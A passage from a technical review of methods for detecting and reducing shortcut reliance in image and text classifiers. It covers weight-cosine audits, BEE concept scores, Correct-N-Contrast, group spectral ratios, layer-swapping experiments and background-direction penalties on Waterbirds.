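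A shortcut could improve the scanner head more than the plane head. The scanner head was right 77.0% of the time on balanced data, where the plane gives no information about the scanner. In the biased data, the plane alone predicts the scanner correctly 70% of the time. A scanner head fitted to these data can therefore improve by using the anatomy, which would raise its cosine with the plane head even if the plane head did not use the scanner. The scanner head's AUROC rose from 91.7% on balanced data to 94.2% on biased data, which is consistent with this. Fitting the scanner head to balanced images, while keeping the backbone and plane head from the biased training, would test whether the cosine rises because the scanner head uses the anatomy or because the plane head uses the scanner.

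The same problem affects other measures that depend on labelled concepts. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a skin-cancer classifier on images without a certain microscope artifact, so the classifier could not have learned to rely on the artifact. They then examined it with test images in which the correlation between the artifact and melanoma increased from 0.30 to 0.94. As the correlation increased, the artifact's share of the total importance assigned by linear probes rose to as much as 12%.

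Their own method divides the embedding's variance among all the concepts and the class at once, and it attributed less than 1% of it to the artifact in the last two layers. These scores are not weight cosines, so the size of the error may differ for WSC.

A metadata variable can also score higher because it is correlated with another variable that the model uses. In a second test, Rane and colleagues added timestamps that mostly appeared together with the microscope artifact, and examined a model that had learned to use the artifact but had never seen a timestamp. The probe's score for timestamps rose with their correlation with the artifact. In ultrasound, scanner and hospital are likely to be correlated too, so a high cosine with one could come from reliance on the other.

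### A model that predicts preterm birth

Wong and colleagues then examined SA-SonoNet, an existing model that uses ultrasound images of the cervix to predict spontaneous birth before 37 weeks. Its last layer produces a map of 14 by 18 numbers, and the model averages these to get its prediction. The clinical head therefore has no learned weights, and Wong and colleagues represent it by a vector of 252 ones. For a metadata head with weights m, the cosine before projection is

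Σ m_i / (√252 · ‖m‖),

which is large when most of the weights have the same sign. Any learned reliance on the scanner must come from the way the backbone fills the map.

They fitted new heads for the metadata and described the resulting cosines in words.

| Attribute | AUROC of the new head | Alignment with the preterm-birth head |
|---|---|---|
| Birth weight | 61.2% | strong |
| Cervical length | 80.0% | moderate |
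| Pixel spacing | 95.3% | moderate |
| Scanner | 77.2% | weak |

Wong and colleagues conclude that the model uses clinically relevant information and does not rely on the scanner. The alignment with cervical length is reassuring, because a short cervix is an established sign of risk. Pixel spacing has a similar alignment but is an imaging setting. The model receives it as an input and may need it to estimate real lengths, but it could also be a shortcut, and we cannot tell which from the cosine.

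The strong result for birth weight needs a different explanation, because nobody knows the birth weight at the time of the scan. Babies born early weigh less, so a head fitted to predict birth weight can rely on predicting preterm birth. This is most likely when the embedding contains little other information about birth weight, and the AUROC of 61.2% suggests that this is the case here.

In the two-dimensional example, raising the noise variance of the attribute coordinate from 0.25 to 4 changes the least-squares probe for the attribute from (0.19, 1) to about (3.03, 1). The probe's cosine with the balanced head (1, 0) rises from 0.19 to 0.95, although that head still ignores the attribute. A probe fitted to balanced data would have a cosine of zero with the head at both noise levels.

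For the scanner, the cosine may be too low, because errors in the estimated weights pull it towards zero, as they do for CDRE's probes. The scanner head was only 56.3% accurate (standard deviation 6.4 points), while a ResNet-50 trained directly on the cervix images recognised the scanner 97.4% of the time. A weak alignment with such a poorly estimated head is therefore only weak evidence that the model does not rely on the scanner. Comparing predictions for the same patient on two scanners would be stronger evidence, if such pairs exist.

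### Variance along the shared direction

Even with perfectly estimated heads, the cosine between their weights does not account for how much the embedding varies along the direction they share. WSC drops the lowest-variance components but gives equal importance to the rest.

Suppose an embedding has two independent coordinates. The first represents the anatomy and has a standard deviation of 1. The second is +s for one scanner and −s for the other, and the two scanners are equally common. The clinical head has weights (1, 0.2) and the scanner head has weights (0, 1), so their cosine is 0.20 for any value of s.

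| s | Weight cosine | Change in clinical score between scanners | Share of score variance due to scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.2 | 1% |
| 5 | 0.20 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 9 | 0.20 | 3.6 | 76% |

The scanner hardly affects the clinical score in the first row, but in the last row changing the scanner moves the score by 3.6 times the standard deviation due to anatomy. Explaining 99% of the variance takes both coordinates in every row, so the projection changes nothing. With 50 components, a cosine of 0.20 is less than 1.5 standard deviations from zero, so an auditor could easily dismiss it as chance.

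We can include the variance by computing the correlation between the two heads' outputs, as Singh's penalty does for two probes. This correlation is 0.10, 0.71 and 0.87 for the three rows. Like Singh's penalty, it needs balanced data or a separate calculation within each class (here, each plane).

The clinical head's inner product with the within-class scanner direction (third column of the table) is a more direct measure, and it does not require a scanner head.

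### Concepts named in text

WSC requires labels for every attribute it tests, so it can't find a shortcut that nobody has labelled. BEE looks for unlabelled shortcuts by comparing class weights with the embeddings of words. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024) applies it to images mainly with CLIP, a model trained to give an image and its caption similar embeddings. This puts class weights, images and phrases in the same vector space.

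BEE starts the weight vector of each class at the text embedding of the class name, for example "fire truck", one of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet. It then trains the weights on the image embeddings with the backbone frozen, so each vector moves from the embedding of the name towards whatever separates that class from the others in the training images.

To get candidate concepts, Păduraru and colleagues generate captions for the images and extract key phrases. They delete words related to the classes with the help of WordNet, a database of word meanings. On the smaller datasets a language model also does part of this filtering. For ImageNet, 368,170 phrases remain. Each phrase c receives a score for each class k,

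score(k, c) = w_k · M(c) − min_j w_j · M(c),

where M(c) is the text embedding of the phrase and the minimum is over all the classes.

For "fire truck", the highest scores are 0.342 for "firefighter spraying", 0.335 for "group of firefighters" and 0.331 for "firefighters". "Hydrant spraying" follows at 0.268 and "flames painted" at 0.254. BEE sorts the smoothed scores and places its cutoff where their curve falls furthest below a straight line from the highest score to the lowest. It treats the phrases above the cutoff as suspected shortcuts.

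Because the score is a difference between class weights, adding the same vector to every class's weights would not change it. But with 1,000 classes, subtracting the minimum does little to select concepts specific to one class. A phrase with a similarity of 0.30 to fire trucks, 0.29 to ambulances and −0.04 to its least similar class would score 0.34 for fire trucks and 0.33 for ambulances. A post on bit-ml, the research team's blog, describes a stricter score that subtracts the highest similarity to any other class, which would give 0.01 for fire trucks. With two classes, the two scores are equal whenever the first is positive.

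The score also mixes what the classifier learned in training with what was there at the start. If w⁰ is the embedding of the class name and Δw is the change during training, then

w · M(c) = w⁰ · M(c) + Δw · M(c).

"Firefighter" and "fire truck" probably had similar text embeddings before training on ImageNet. Other high scores, such as "osprey" for bald eagle and "kettle" for coffeemaker, may mostly reflect related meanings. The total still describes the final classifier, but ranking phrases by the second term alone would better show what the dataset added. Păduraru and colleagues acknowledge that formally separating the two sources is an open problem.

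### Tests on images

Păduraru and colleagues tested three of the suspected shortcuts by generating images with FLUX.1-dev. They made 1,000 images for each prompt and checked by hand that the images matched it. One set showed only an animal, and the other showed the same animal with the suspected concept. None of the images showed the class the concept was supposed to suggest.

| Animal and added concept | Suggested class | Animal recognised, alone | Animal recognised, with concept | Suggested class predicted, with concept |
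|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peafowl, firemen | fire truck | 100% | 5.3% | 93.4% |
| Mexican hairless dog, man reading a newspaper | crossword | 47.5% | 0.9% | 36.6% |
| Bernese mountain dog, shrimp and pasta | American lobster | 99.8% | 10.6% | 37.2% |

The last column is better evidence than the drop in accuracy because the classifier never predicted the suggested class when the animal was alone. Part of the drop could occur because a second subject makes the animal less prominent. With shrimp and pasta, for example, about 52% of the images were classified as neither the dog nor the lobster. Clutter alone would be unlikely to make the classifier assign 93.4% of the peafowl images to a single class. Images of peafowl beside people in other uniforms would show how specific the effect is to firefighters.

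The shortcut also affects images that FLUX did not generate, though its effect on them may be considerably smaller. In a smaller test with 20 ChatGPT-4o images of each kind, accuracy on peafowl fell from 100% to 50% when a firefighter was present, and every error was a prediction of "fire truck". Păduraru and colleagues found similar results with real photographs from a news search.

Networks trained on ImageNet without CLIP also made more errors on the FLUX images with firemen, which supports the idea that the association comes partly from the dataset. The size of the increase depended on both the training procedure and the network's design. A ResNet-50 correctly classified 30.1% of the peafowl in these images with an older set of published weights and 80.1% with a newer set.

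On datasets with a known shortcut, BEE's lists match the group labels. The top phrases are "forest floor" for landbirds and "swimming in the water" for waterbirds, and "man" appears in the list for non-blond hair on CelebA. These matches are useful checks, but a phrase's rank does not measure how much it affects predictions.

In a classifier of chest X-ray reports, BEE linked "chest examination" to the label for no abnormal finding. Adding the phrase to every report lowered the classifier's recall on abnormal cases by only 2.2 points. As with WSC, the inner product of a weight vector and a concept direction does not measure how far the concept moves the embedding of a real input.

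Păduraru and colleagues also used the named concepts in a penalty that makes all class weights equally similar to each concept. They trained linear heads on three datasets with the rare groups removed, so no training example contradicted the shortcut. The table shows worst-group accuracy, including for a control that used randomly chosen concepts unrelated to the classes.

| Dataset | ERM | Penalty with random concepts | Penalty with BEE's concepts |
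|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 43.2% | 46.6% | 57.9% |
| CelebA | 9.6% | 9.4% | 10.4% |
| CivilComments | 18.6% | 19.1% | 31.3% |

The gains on Waterbirds and CivilComments are evidence that BEE identified directions the heads were using, since random concepts helped much less. On CelebA the penalty made almost no difference, even though "man" was among BEE's concepts, possibly because the text embedding of "man" points in a different direction from the average difference between image embeddings of men and women. CLIP's text and image embeddings occupy separate regions, so a head can be insensitive to the word's direction and still respond to the visual attribute. Comparing the text direction with the difference between image embeddings of men and women within each class would test this.

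## Measures that use no single direction

A direction between two means does not capture how widely the embeddings scatter around those means, and it describes only one layer of the network. The main alternatives to a cosine measure distances between individual examples, the spread of each group, or the contribution of each layer to the model's errors. All of them need attribute labels, and some need much more.

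### Distances between individual examples

Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-N-Contrast*, measured how far apart a network places examples that share a class but differ in the attribute. For two such groups G and G′, the measure is

L_align = average of ‖z − z′‖ over all pairs with z in G and z′ in G′.

The alignment loss is low when the network places the two groups close together. Despite its name, it does not measure alignment to a direction.

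BiasFlow's W-IBMI compares only the group means, whereas the pairwise distance also depends on the spread. The squared version splits exactly into the two parts:

average of ‖z − z′‖² = ‖μ − μ′‖² + tr Σ + tr Σ′,

where μ and μ′ are the group means and tr Σ and tr Σ′ are the total variances of the groups. In the first two-dimensional example, this is 4 + 1.25 + 1.25 = 6.5, and it falls to 2.5 when the embedding stops encoding the attribute. A positive distance is therefore ambiguous, because two groups with identical distributions also have one. A distance of zero is much stronger evidence than a W-IBMI of zero. All examples of the class then have the same embedding, so no classifier, linear or not, can recover the attribute within the class.

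Zhang and colleagues also estimated the mutual information between the embedding and each label, which is how much knowing the embedding reduces uncertainty about the label. True mutual information includes nonlinear dependence, but their estimate includes only what a linear probe can extract, because they computed it from the predicted probabilities of a logistic regression.

They tested both measures on handwritten digits with five classes (0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on) and five colors. In each class, a chosen fraction of the training images had that class's usual color. The other training images and all the test images had random colors. As the fraction increased, the worst-group accuracy of ERM models fell and the pairwise distance rose. Mutual information with color rose while mutual information with the class fell, and accuracy dropped most when mutual information was higher with color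 than with the class. At a fraction of 99.5%, ERM's worst-group accuracy was 0% and its average accuracy was 20.1%, about what a classifier that used only color would score.

The relation is clear, but changing the fraction changes the data, the errors and the embedding at once. Any measure that rises with the correlation in the data, including the pooled cosine, would show the same pattern. A harder test keeps the data fixed and changes the training method.

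### A bound on the worst group's loss

Zhang and colleagues also proved that the pairwise distance limits how much worse one group can do than its class as a whole. With probability at least 1 − δ, each class satisfies

worst-group loss − average loss ≤ B · C₁ · L_align + C₂ · √(8 ln(k/δ) / n).

Here L_align is the largest distance between any two groups of the class, k is the number of groups in the class, and n is the size of the smallest group. The constant B bounds the norm of the head's weight matrix, C₁ bounds how fast the loss can change with the head's output, and C₂ is the largest possible loss.

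In the proof, the difference between two groups' average losses equals the average difference in loss over all pairs with one example from each group. For any one pair, the losses differ by at most C₁ times the distance between the head's two outputs, and that distance is at most B times the distance between the two embeddings. Averaging over pairs gives the first term. The second term accounts for sampling error.

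One advantage of the bound is that it includes the size of the head's weights. Doubling every embedding and halving the weights changes L_align but not B · L_align.

But the bound is loose for small groups. With a loss between 0 and 1 and δ = 0.05, the sampling term alone is 0.73 for the 56 waterbirds over land and 0.15 for the 1,387 blond men in CelebA. The sampling argument also assumes that the model does not depend on the examples, although the network trained on them. A network that has memorised the 56 waterbirds could place them close to the other waterbirds without doing the same for new images.

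The bound also doesn't depend on the direction of the head's weights, so a difference that has no effect on the head's output counts as much as one that does. In the first two-dimensional example, the ERM head and the balanced head would get the same bound if scaled to the same length, despite their very different worst-group errors.

### Contrastive training

Correct-N-Contrast (CNC), the training method in the same paper, doesn't need attribute labels for the training images. Its first stage trains a strongly regularised ERM model, whose predictions tend to follow the shortcut, so CNC uses them as guesses of the attribute. These guesses matched the true attribute for 94.7% of Waterbirds images and 84.0% of CelebA images.

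The second stage trains a new network on sets of examples. Each set has an anchor z, several positives z⁺ with the same class but a different ERM prediction, and several negatives z⁻ with a different class but the same ERM prediction. A waterbird over water might have waterbirds over land as positives and landbirds over water as negatives. The contrastive loss is the average over the positives of

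−log [ exp(z · z⁺/τ) / (Σ exp(z · z⁺/τ) + Σ exp(z · z⁻/τ)) ],

where the sums run over all the positives and all the negatives, and τ controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. CNC scales the embeddings to length 1 for this loss, so each inner product is a cosine between two individual examples. Since ‖z − z⁺‖² = 2 − 2 z · z⁺, raising the cosine with a positive lowers the pairwise distance. The full loss gives the contrastive term a weight of 0.75 and ordinary classification loss a weight of 0.25.

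CNC reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.5% on Waterbirds and 88.8% on CelebA. JTT reached 83.8% and 81.5%, and GroupDRO reached 89.9% and 88.9%. On CivilComments, CNC's worst-group accuracy was about the same as JTT's, but its average accuracy was lower, at 81.7% compared with 91.1%.

Zhang and colleagues then varied how CNC chooses its examples. In one version, they replaced the contrastive loss with the pairwise distance itself. The table gives the distance, the estimated information about the attribute, and the worst-group accuracy.

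| Version | Waterbirds: distance | Information | Worst group | CelebA: distance | Information | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNC | 0.602 | 0.002 | 88.5% | 0.300 | 0.145 | 88.8% |
| Negatives chosen by ERM prediction only | 0.667 | 0.016 | 86.1% | 0.337 | 0.213 | 75.0% |
| Negatives chosen by class only | 0.622 | 0.160 | 82.2% | 0.345 | 0.238 | 79.2% |
| Positives and negatives chosen by class only | 0.693 | 0.484 | 62.3% | 0.383 | 0.322 | 61.5% |
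| Distance minimised directly | 0.216 | 0.327 | 88.9% | 0.259 | 0.159 | 85.9% |

In the first four rows, both measures track accuracy fairly well on fixed data. Ranking by information about the background puts the four Waterbirds versions in the right order, and the other three comparisons each have one pair out of order. This is better than IBMI did across training methods, though four versions of one method are an easier test than six different methods.

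The relation does not hold in the last row. On Waterbirds, the distance fell by almost two-thirds, but information about the background rose from 0.002 to 0.327. Worst-group accuracy hardly changed, and average accuracy fell from 90.9% to 82.3%. A network can lower the distance by moving all its embeddings closer together without removing the attribute. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the negatives, which force the contrastive version to keep the classes apart.

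The same row is also an example of encoding without reliance. The embedding had more linearly readable information about the background (0.327) than about the bird (0.252), yet the worst group did as well as it did with CNC.

The information estimates for CelebA have a floor because hair color and sex are correlated in the test set too. Based on the group sizes, an embedding that encoded hair color perfectly and nothing else would score about 0.04. The Waterbirds test set is balanced, so its estimates have no such floor.

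Zhang and colleagues tried domain-adversarial training, which trains the backbone so that a second classifier cannot recover the attribute from the embedding. With guessed attributes, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 37.4%, compared with 62.6% for ERM. They suggest that it failed because it matches groups without regard to class. Deng and colleagues put CNC in the same family as their own within-class penalty.

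CNC's gains, like the robustness from BiasFlow's penalty, did not last through further ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues trained the backbone with the contrastive loss alone, then fine-tuned the whole network on the biased data, and a large gap between worst-group and average accuracy returned.

CNC still needs attribute labels on a validation set for tuning, and computing either measure also requires attribute labels. Training is also slow. On CelebA, the first stage took 3 hours and the second took 32 hours on one GPU.

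### The spread of each group

Two groups can have the same mean embedding but different error rates. Suppose the head's score for the correct class averages 2 in both groups, with a standard deviation of 1 in the common group and 2 in the rare one. If a score below zero is an error, the error rates are 2.3% and 16%. W-IBMI is zero here, and the within-class cosine is undefined.

Kaushik, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Balanced Data, Imbalanced Spectra*, proposed differences in spread as an explanation for why classifiers do worse on some classes than others even when all classes are equally common. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, applied the idea to groups. They computed the covariance matrix of each group's embeddings and took its largest eigenvalue, λ₁, which is the group's variance along the direction where it varies most. For each class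 they then computed

ρ = λ₁(minority group) / λ₁(majority group).

Each group has its own direction of greatest variance, so ρ compares the amount of spread in each group but not its direction. Multiplying all embeddings by a constant changes W-IBMI and the pairwise distance but not ρ.

They fine-tuned an image network on Waterbirds and CelebA and a language model on CivilComments and MultiNLI, three times each, using the best class-balancing method for each dataset. The ratio was at least 1 for every class in every run, except for non-blond hair in one CelebA run. This exception is unsurprising because the non-blond class has almost as many men as women. The group with the largest λ₁ was always a minority group, but not always the one with the lowest accuracy.

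LaBonte and colleagues checked whether the class with the largest ratio ρ also had the largest accuracy gap between its majority and minority groups. It did in all three runs on CelebA and CivilComments, in two of three on Waterbirds, and in one of three on MultiNLI.

Nine matches out of 12 is better than the 5.5 expected from guessing, but the runs on one dataset are not independent. Choosing the class whose two groups differ most in relative size would do almost as well, matching in seven runs. This rule fails on Waterbirds, where the two classes have almost the same ratio (19.0 and 18.9 to 1). The comparison also shows only which class has the larger gap, so it can't establish whether a model with a higher ρ has a larger gap than another model.

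Sampling error could account for part of the ratio. The largest eigenvalue of an estimated covariance matrix tends to be too high, especially for small groups. The two waterbird groups have 56 and 1,057 training images, and the image network's embedding has 640 coordinates. If the variance were equal in all directions and the same in both groups, the Marchenko–Pastur law would predict a ratio of about 6 from these sizes alone. Real embeddings concentrate their variance in fewer directions, which should make the error smaller. Comparing the 56 images with random samples of 56 from the majority group would show how much of the ratio remains when the groups are the same size.

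The ratio also leaves out the head, so the extra variance may lie in a direction that doesn't affect the score. It takes little compute because it requires no retraining, but it does require group labels and can't be computed when a minority group is missing from the data.

### Swapping clean and skewed training between layers

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, asked which parts of a network cause the errors, whereas the measures so far describe an embedding after training. They made a clean version of each training set, in which the spurious attribute did not predict the class, and a skewed version, in which it usually did. They then trained the early layers on one version and the later layers on the other.

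Let e(early, late) be the error on clean test data when the early and late layers learn from the versions named in the brackets. They define two quantities:

encoding by the early layers = e(skewed, skewed) − e(clean, skewed)

forgetting by the early layers = e(skewed, clean) − e(clean, clean)

For encoding, the late layers are trained on skewed data in both cases, so the difference comes from how strongly the early layers bias them toward the shortcut. For forgetting, the late layers are trained on clean data in both cases, so any extra error means that the early layers trained on skewed data have lost information about the core feature.

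The two networks train at the same time on matching batches and share their early layers, so the late layers adapt gradually to the layers below them.

Tsoy and Konstantinov divided each network into six blocks, the last being the linear head, and moved the boundary between early and late blocks one block at a time. The table shows the percentage of the total increase in error from skewed training that each block of a ResNet-18 added. The shortcut was a watermark on CIFAR-10, the background on Waterbirds, and sex on CelebA.

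| Quantity | Dataset | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding | CIFAR-10 | 2.4 | 10.5 | 26.1 | 45.6 | 15.7 | 0.1 |
| Encoding | Waterbirds | 6.7 | 11.7 | 18.9 | 27.2 | 35.4 | 0.4 |
| Encoding | CelebA | 0.7 | −3.2 | 9.2 | 23.0 | 64.5 | 6.2 |
| Forgetting | CIFAR-10 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 19.3 | 76.1 |
| Forgetting | Waterbirds | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 28.6 | 67.0 |
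| Forgetting | CelebA | −0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 15.9 | 80.2 |

Encoding builds up through the backbone, earlier for the watermark than for sex, while forgetting is concentrated at the end of the network. A linear head has no features of its own to forget, although Tsoy and Konstantinov say that the last layer plays a major role in forgetting. The 67.0% for Waterbirds is the share of the extra error that disappears when only the head learns from clean data. This fits the DFR results, in which a new head repaired most of the damage. The other third of the extra error remains because the skewed backbone represents the bird less well.

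The head's encoding share of 0.4% means that a head trained on skewed data made almost no extra errors on a clean backbone. The GroupDRO backbone in the BiasFlow experiments did not protect against a biased head. That backbone had been trained on correlated data, whereas the clean one's training did not encourage it to represent the background as a cue for the class. The two studies also use different error measures, and Tsoy and Konstantinov report average error.

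No single block was responsible for the extra error. In a second experiment, only one block learned from a different training set than the rest. For a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, the encoding shares of the six blocks added up to 151% and the forgetting shares to 3%. Training any one of the middle blocks on clean data removed a quarter to a half of the extra error, but skewing one block did almost no harm if the others learned from clean data.

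A share can even be negative. In a VGG-11 network on CelebA, making only the fifth block clean raised the error from 21.3% to 32.5%. Tsoy and Konstantinov suggest that this block was poorly suited to encoding the shortcut, so the surrounding blocks mixed the shortcut with the core features and corrupted them. A block's share therefore depends on how it interacts with the other blocks.

The location of encoding depended mainly on the dataset and the type of network, which together explained 83.8% of its variance (87.0% according to the paper's introduction). Knowing the location helped predict which blocks would benefit from a changed learning rate or from freezing, but not which would benefit from a changed weight decay.

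*SpurAudio* (2026) looked for the shortcut more simply, by fitting classifiers to the output of each stage of two audio networks. In the smaller network, changing the background sound lowered the classifiers' accuracy by 5 to 10 points even at the first stage. This shows where a classifier can pick up the shortcut, but not which layers' training made the final model rely on it.

Researchers can answer that second question by swapping the training data, but they need a clean version of the training set. This is easy to make for a watermark, but making one for CelebA meant discarding images. They also have to train many networks, and the fine-tuning experiments alone took about 790 GPU-hours. The result describes a type of network trained in a certain way, so it can't be used to check a finished model whose training nobody can repeat.

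## Penalising reliance on the background direction in Waterbirds

Swapping training data between layers requires a clean version of the whole training set. Fel and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, used a training set with no exceptions to the shortcut and found the background direction with only 64 extra birds, each pasted onto both kinds of scene. They then penalised the change in the network's output along that direction. They also tracked the embedding during training, which shows where the background information went.

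### A training set without exceptions

Fel and colleagues built their own version of Waterbirds, with 2,066 training birds. In the training set, every waterbird appears over water and every landbird over land, so the background predicts the label as well as the bird does. GroupDRO, JTT and DFR all need examples that contradict the shortcut, and this training set has none. The test set places each of 256 other birds, half of them waterbirds, on both backgrounds. This gives 128 images for each of the four combinations of bird and background, so one image changes a group's accuracy by 0.8 percentage points.

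The main network is DINOv2, whose embeddings have 384 numbers. For each of the 64 extra birds, the embedding of the bird over land is subtracted from the embedding of the same bird over water. The average of these differences, scaled to length 1, is the background direction v.

Each bird appears once on each background, so class composition cannot affect v, and computing v needs no class labels. The subtraction also cancels much of the variation between birds. On the standard dataset, the within-class direction does not benefit from this cancellation, because the 56 waterbirds over land are different birds from those over water.

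### Penalising sensitivity

The training loss is

L = L_task + λ · E[ν²],

where ν measures how much the head's score s(z) depends on the embedding's background coordinate, z · v. Fel and colleagues compared seven versions of ν. The table shows three of them, with the resulting penalty for a linear head with weights w.

| Version | ν | Penalty for a linear head |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | ∇s(z) · v | (w · v)² |
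| Gradient × input | (∇s(z) · v)(z · v) | (w · v)² · E[(z · v)²] |
| Shuffle | s(z′) − s(z) | (w · v)² · 2 Var(z · v) |

The gradient version measures how fast the score changes when the embedding moves slightly along v. Multiplying this slope by z · v estimates how much the background coordinate contributes to the score. In the shuffle version, z′ is z with its background coordinate replaced by that of another image, so ν is the actual change in the score.

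For a linear head, all three penalties are multiples of (w · v)², which equals ‖w‖² times the squared cosine between w and v. Like SCER, they therefore penalise the head's alignment with the background, but squaring prevents the overshoot that SCER's signed term allows.

Fel and colleagues prove that, with fixed embeddings and a linear head, all seven versions have the same solutions for any λ above zero, as long as some head can reach the lowest task loss without using v. If the core feature is too noisy for that, the solutions depend on the strength of the penalty.

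In the first two-dimensional example, where class and attribute are perfectly correlated, adding λ(w · v)² to the mean squared error lowers the worst-group error of the least-squares head from 91% to 43% at λ = 1 and 18% at λ = 10. The worst-group error approaches 16%, the error of the head (1, 0), only as λ goes to infinity.

Gradient penalties along concept directions predate this work. In *From Hope to Safety*, Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned image networks after adding the squared gradient of the output along a concept direction to the loss. Pahde and colleagues used the same kind of penalty in the correction experiments described earlier. A previous method, Right for the Right Reasons, penalised gradients at chosen pixels, but it did little against artifacts that cover the whole image, such as a change in brightness.

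Dreyer and colleagues tested three network designs on four datasets. In all 12 combinations, their penalty gave the highest or joint highest accuracy on images containing the artifact. One of the shortcuts occurs naturally in CelebA, where people with visible collars are less often blond. The penalty raised a ResNet-18's accuracy at predicting hair color from 58.3% to 75.3% on images with collars, but lowered it from 96.8% to 95.8% on the clean test set. Across all combinations, clean accuracy fell by at most 5.5 points.

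They could also restrict the penalty to one class. A network could then learn to ignore a printed timestamp when recognising a tench (a fish) but still use similar features to recognise a digital clock.

Dreyer and colleagues froze every layer up to the one where they measured the concept direction, to keep that direction from moving. Fel and colleagues also trained networks without this restriction.

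### Worst-group accuracy

Training the whole network with ERM gave a worst-group accuracy of 51.6%. A classifier that used only the background would score zero on birds over the wrong background, so the ERM network must have relied partly on the bird. With a penalty at the last layer, worst-group accuracy was between 93% and 97.7%, depending on the version, a difference of about six images in the worst group.

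At block 9, an intermediate layer, results ranged from 85.9% for gradient × input to 93.8% for shuffle. These were better than the results of deleting the background direction from the embedding at the same block. All figures are averages over three runs.

When the backbone was frozen, all seven penalties reached more than 95% with a linear head and more than 94% with a three-layer head. The embeddings could not change, so the whole gain came from the head relying less on the background. Methods that delete the background direction did about as well in this setting.

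The choice of direction mattered more than the version of the penalty. With frozen embeddings, worst-group accuracy was about 90% when the direction was the difference of means and about 80% when it came from a logistic probe.

### Why the background regrows outside the penalised direction

When Fel and colleagues trained the whole network and kept the penalty on the initial background direction, v₀, worst-group accuracy still rose. But when they recomputed the background direction from the pairs during training, it had moved away from v₀, whereas it barely moved without a penalty. The network was encoding the background along a new direction that the penalty did not cover.

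They explain this with a network of two linear layers. Its input x consists of several core features and one background feature b, which has mean 0 and variance 1. The first layer computes the embedding z = Wx. For a linear head, an infinitely strong penalty has the same effect on training as deleting the penalised direction, so they study deletion. Let a be the unit vector along which the embedding encodes b, and let P = I − aaᵀ be the matrix that removes it. The score is then

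s = w · PWx.

Let e = s − y be the error on one example, and let the loss be half the mean squared error. The derivative of the score with respect to W is (Pw)xᵀ, so small gradient steps change W at the rate

dW/dt = −(Pw) E[e x]ᵀ.

The column W_b of this matrix gives the embedding's response to the background. It changes at the rate

dW_b/dt = −(Pw) E[e b].

Pw is orthogonal to a, so the encoding of the background along a does not change. A new encoding of the background grows along Pw, the direction the head uses to read the core features.

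The rate follows from the error just after the deletion. Suppose that the network had already learned the best linear prediction of y, in which the background has the coefficient β, and that the deletion removes only the background term. The error now contains −βb, so E[e b] = −β and

dW_b/dt = β · Pw.

The score depends on the background through w · PW_b, which is zero immediately after the deletion. Its initial growth rate is therefore

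β‖Pw‖².

This rate does not depend on how much of the old encoding is left, so even deleting it completely does not delay the regrowth. If Pw has length 1 and the learning rate is 0.05, the first step restores 5% of the original dependence. Regrowth could be avoided only if the errors did not correlate with the background or if Pw were zero, in which case the head could not read the core features either.

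Stopping training early can preserve some of the benefit. If the background correlates with the core features, the network can recover part of its lost accuracy by relying more on those features. In a simplified version of the model with a correlation of 0.95, when the loss has fallen by 98% of its earlier increase, the dependence on the background has returned to only 53% of its original value. If the background were uncorrelated with the core features, the dependence would have returned to 86% at the same loss. Further training restores the rest of the dependence.

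The same equation suggests why BiasFlow's penalised backbones lost most of their robustness in further ERM training. Without a penalty, w replaces Pw, and any remaining error that correlates with sex starts training the backbone to encode sex again. On perfectly correlated Waterbirds, the pressure to encode the background again should fade, because a network that classifies every training bird correctly and confidently from the bird alone has almost no error left.

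### Refreshing the direction

Fel and colleagues dealt with the regrowth by recomputing v from the pairs during training, every 100 steps in their main experiments.

To find out how often a refresh is necessary, they compared intervals of 50, 500 and 5,000 steps, with ten runs per interval and the gradient × input penalty applied at the last layer. With a refresh every 50 steps, worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to about 95% after the first refresh and stayed there.

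At each refresh, the distance between the mean embeddings for land and water fell sharply, as did the score's dependence on the background. The longer intervals gave both time to grow again before the next refresh. Worst-group accuracy dropped temporarily after refreshes and went longer without improving.

In the linear model, a refresh also restarts the regrowth it is meant to stop. Penalising the new encoding brings back errors that correlate with the background, and these errors make the network encode the background again. Each regrowth is slower than the last if the network is also learning to classify the birds without the background. The best interval between refreshes therefore depends on the learning rate. The backbone's learning rate was only 10⁻⁶ in this experiment, so 50 steps could be far too long for a network that trains faster.

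### Erasure through the activation

Even when the penalty tracks the background, training can reduce the penalty either by making the head stop using the background or by making the backbone stop encoding it. The version of the penalty affects which of these happens.

ReLU units output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, so in a head made of them, the slope of the score depends on the embedding only through which units are active. The gradient penalty then changes the head but has no direct effect on the backbone. This is only approximately true in these experiments because the heads use GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU. The gradient × input penalty also contains z · v, which the backbone controls. If z · v is zero for every image, this penalty is zero, even if the head would respond strongly to the background.

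The gradient penalty moved the means of the four groups but left them apart. The gradient × input penalty, used with a regularly refreshed direction, merged the land and water means of each class. Yet both penalties greatly improved worst-group accuracy.

Fel and colleagues then multiplied the part of the gradient that passes through z · v by a factor between 0 and 1. At low values, the background remained as readable along the original direction as it was after ERM. Above a threshold, which was lower for stronger penalties, this readability collapsed. One can therefore penalise reliance while leaving the background information in the embedding by setting the factor to zero.

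The gradient × input penalty erases background information more completely in some networks than in others. In three DINOv2 runs, the AUROC of newly fitted linear and nonlinear probes for the background fell from 0.98 to 0.84, which is a large drop but still well above chance. In a ResNet-50 with the same penalty, the background remained linearly readable throughout training.

### LEACE and the covariances

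Another approach is to delete the attribute from the embedding instead of penalising its use. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess at predicting an attribute, under any convex loss, if and only if the mean embedding is the same for every value of the attribute.

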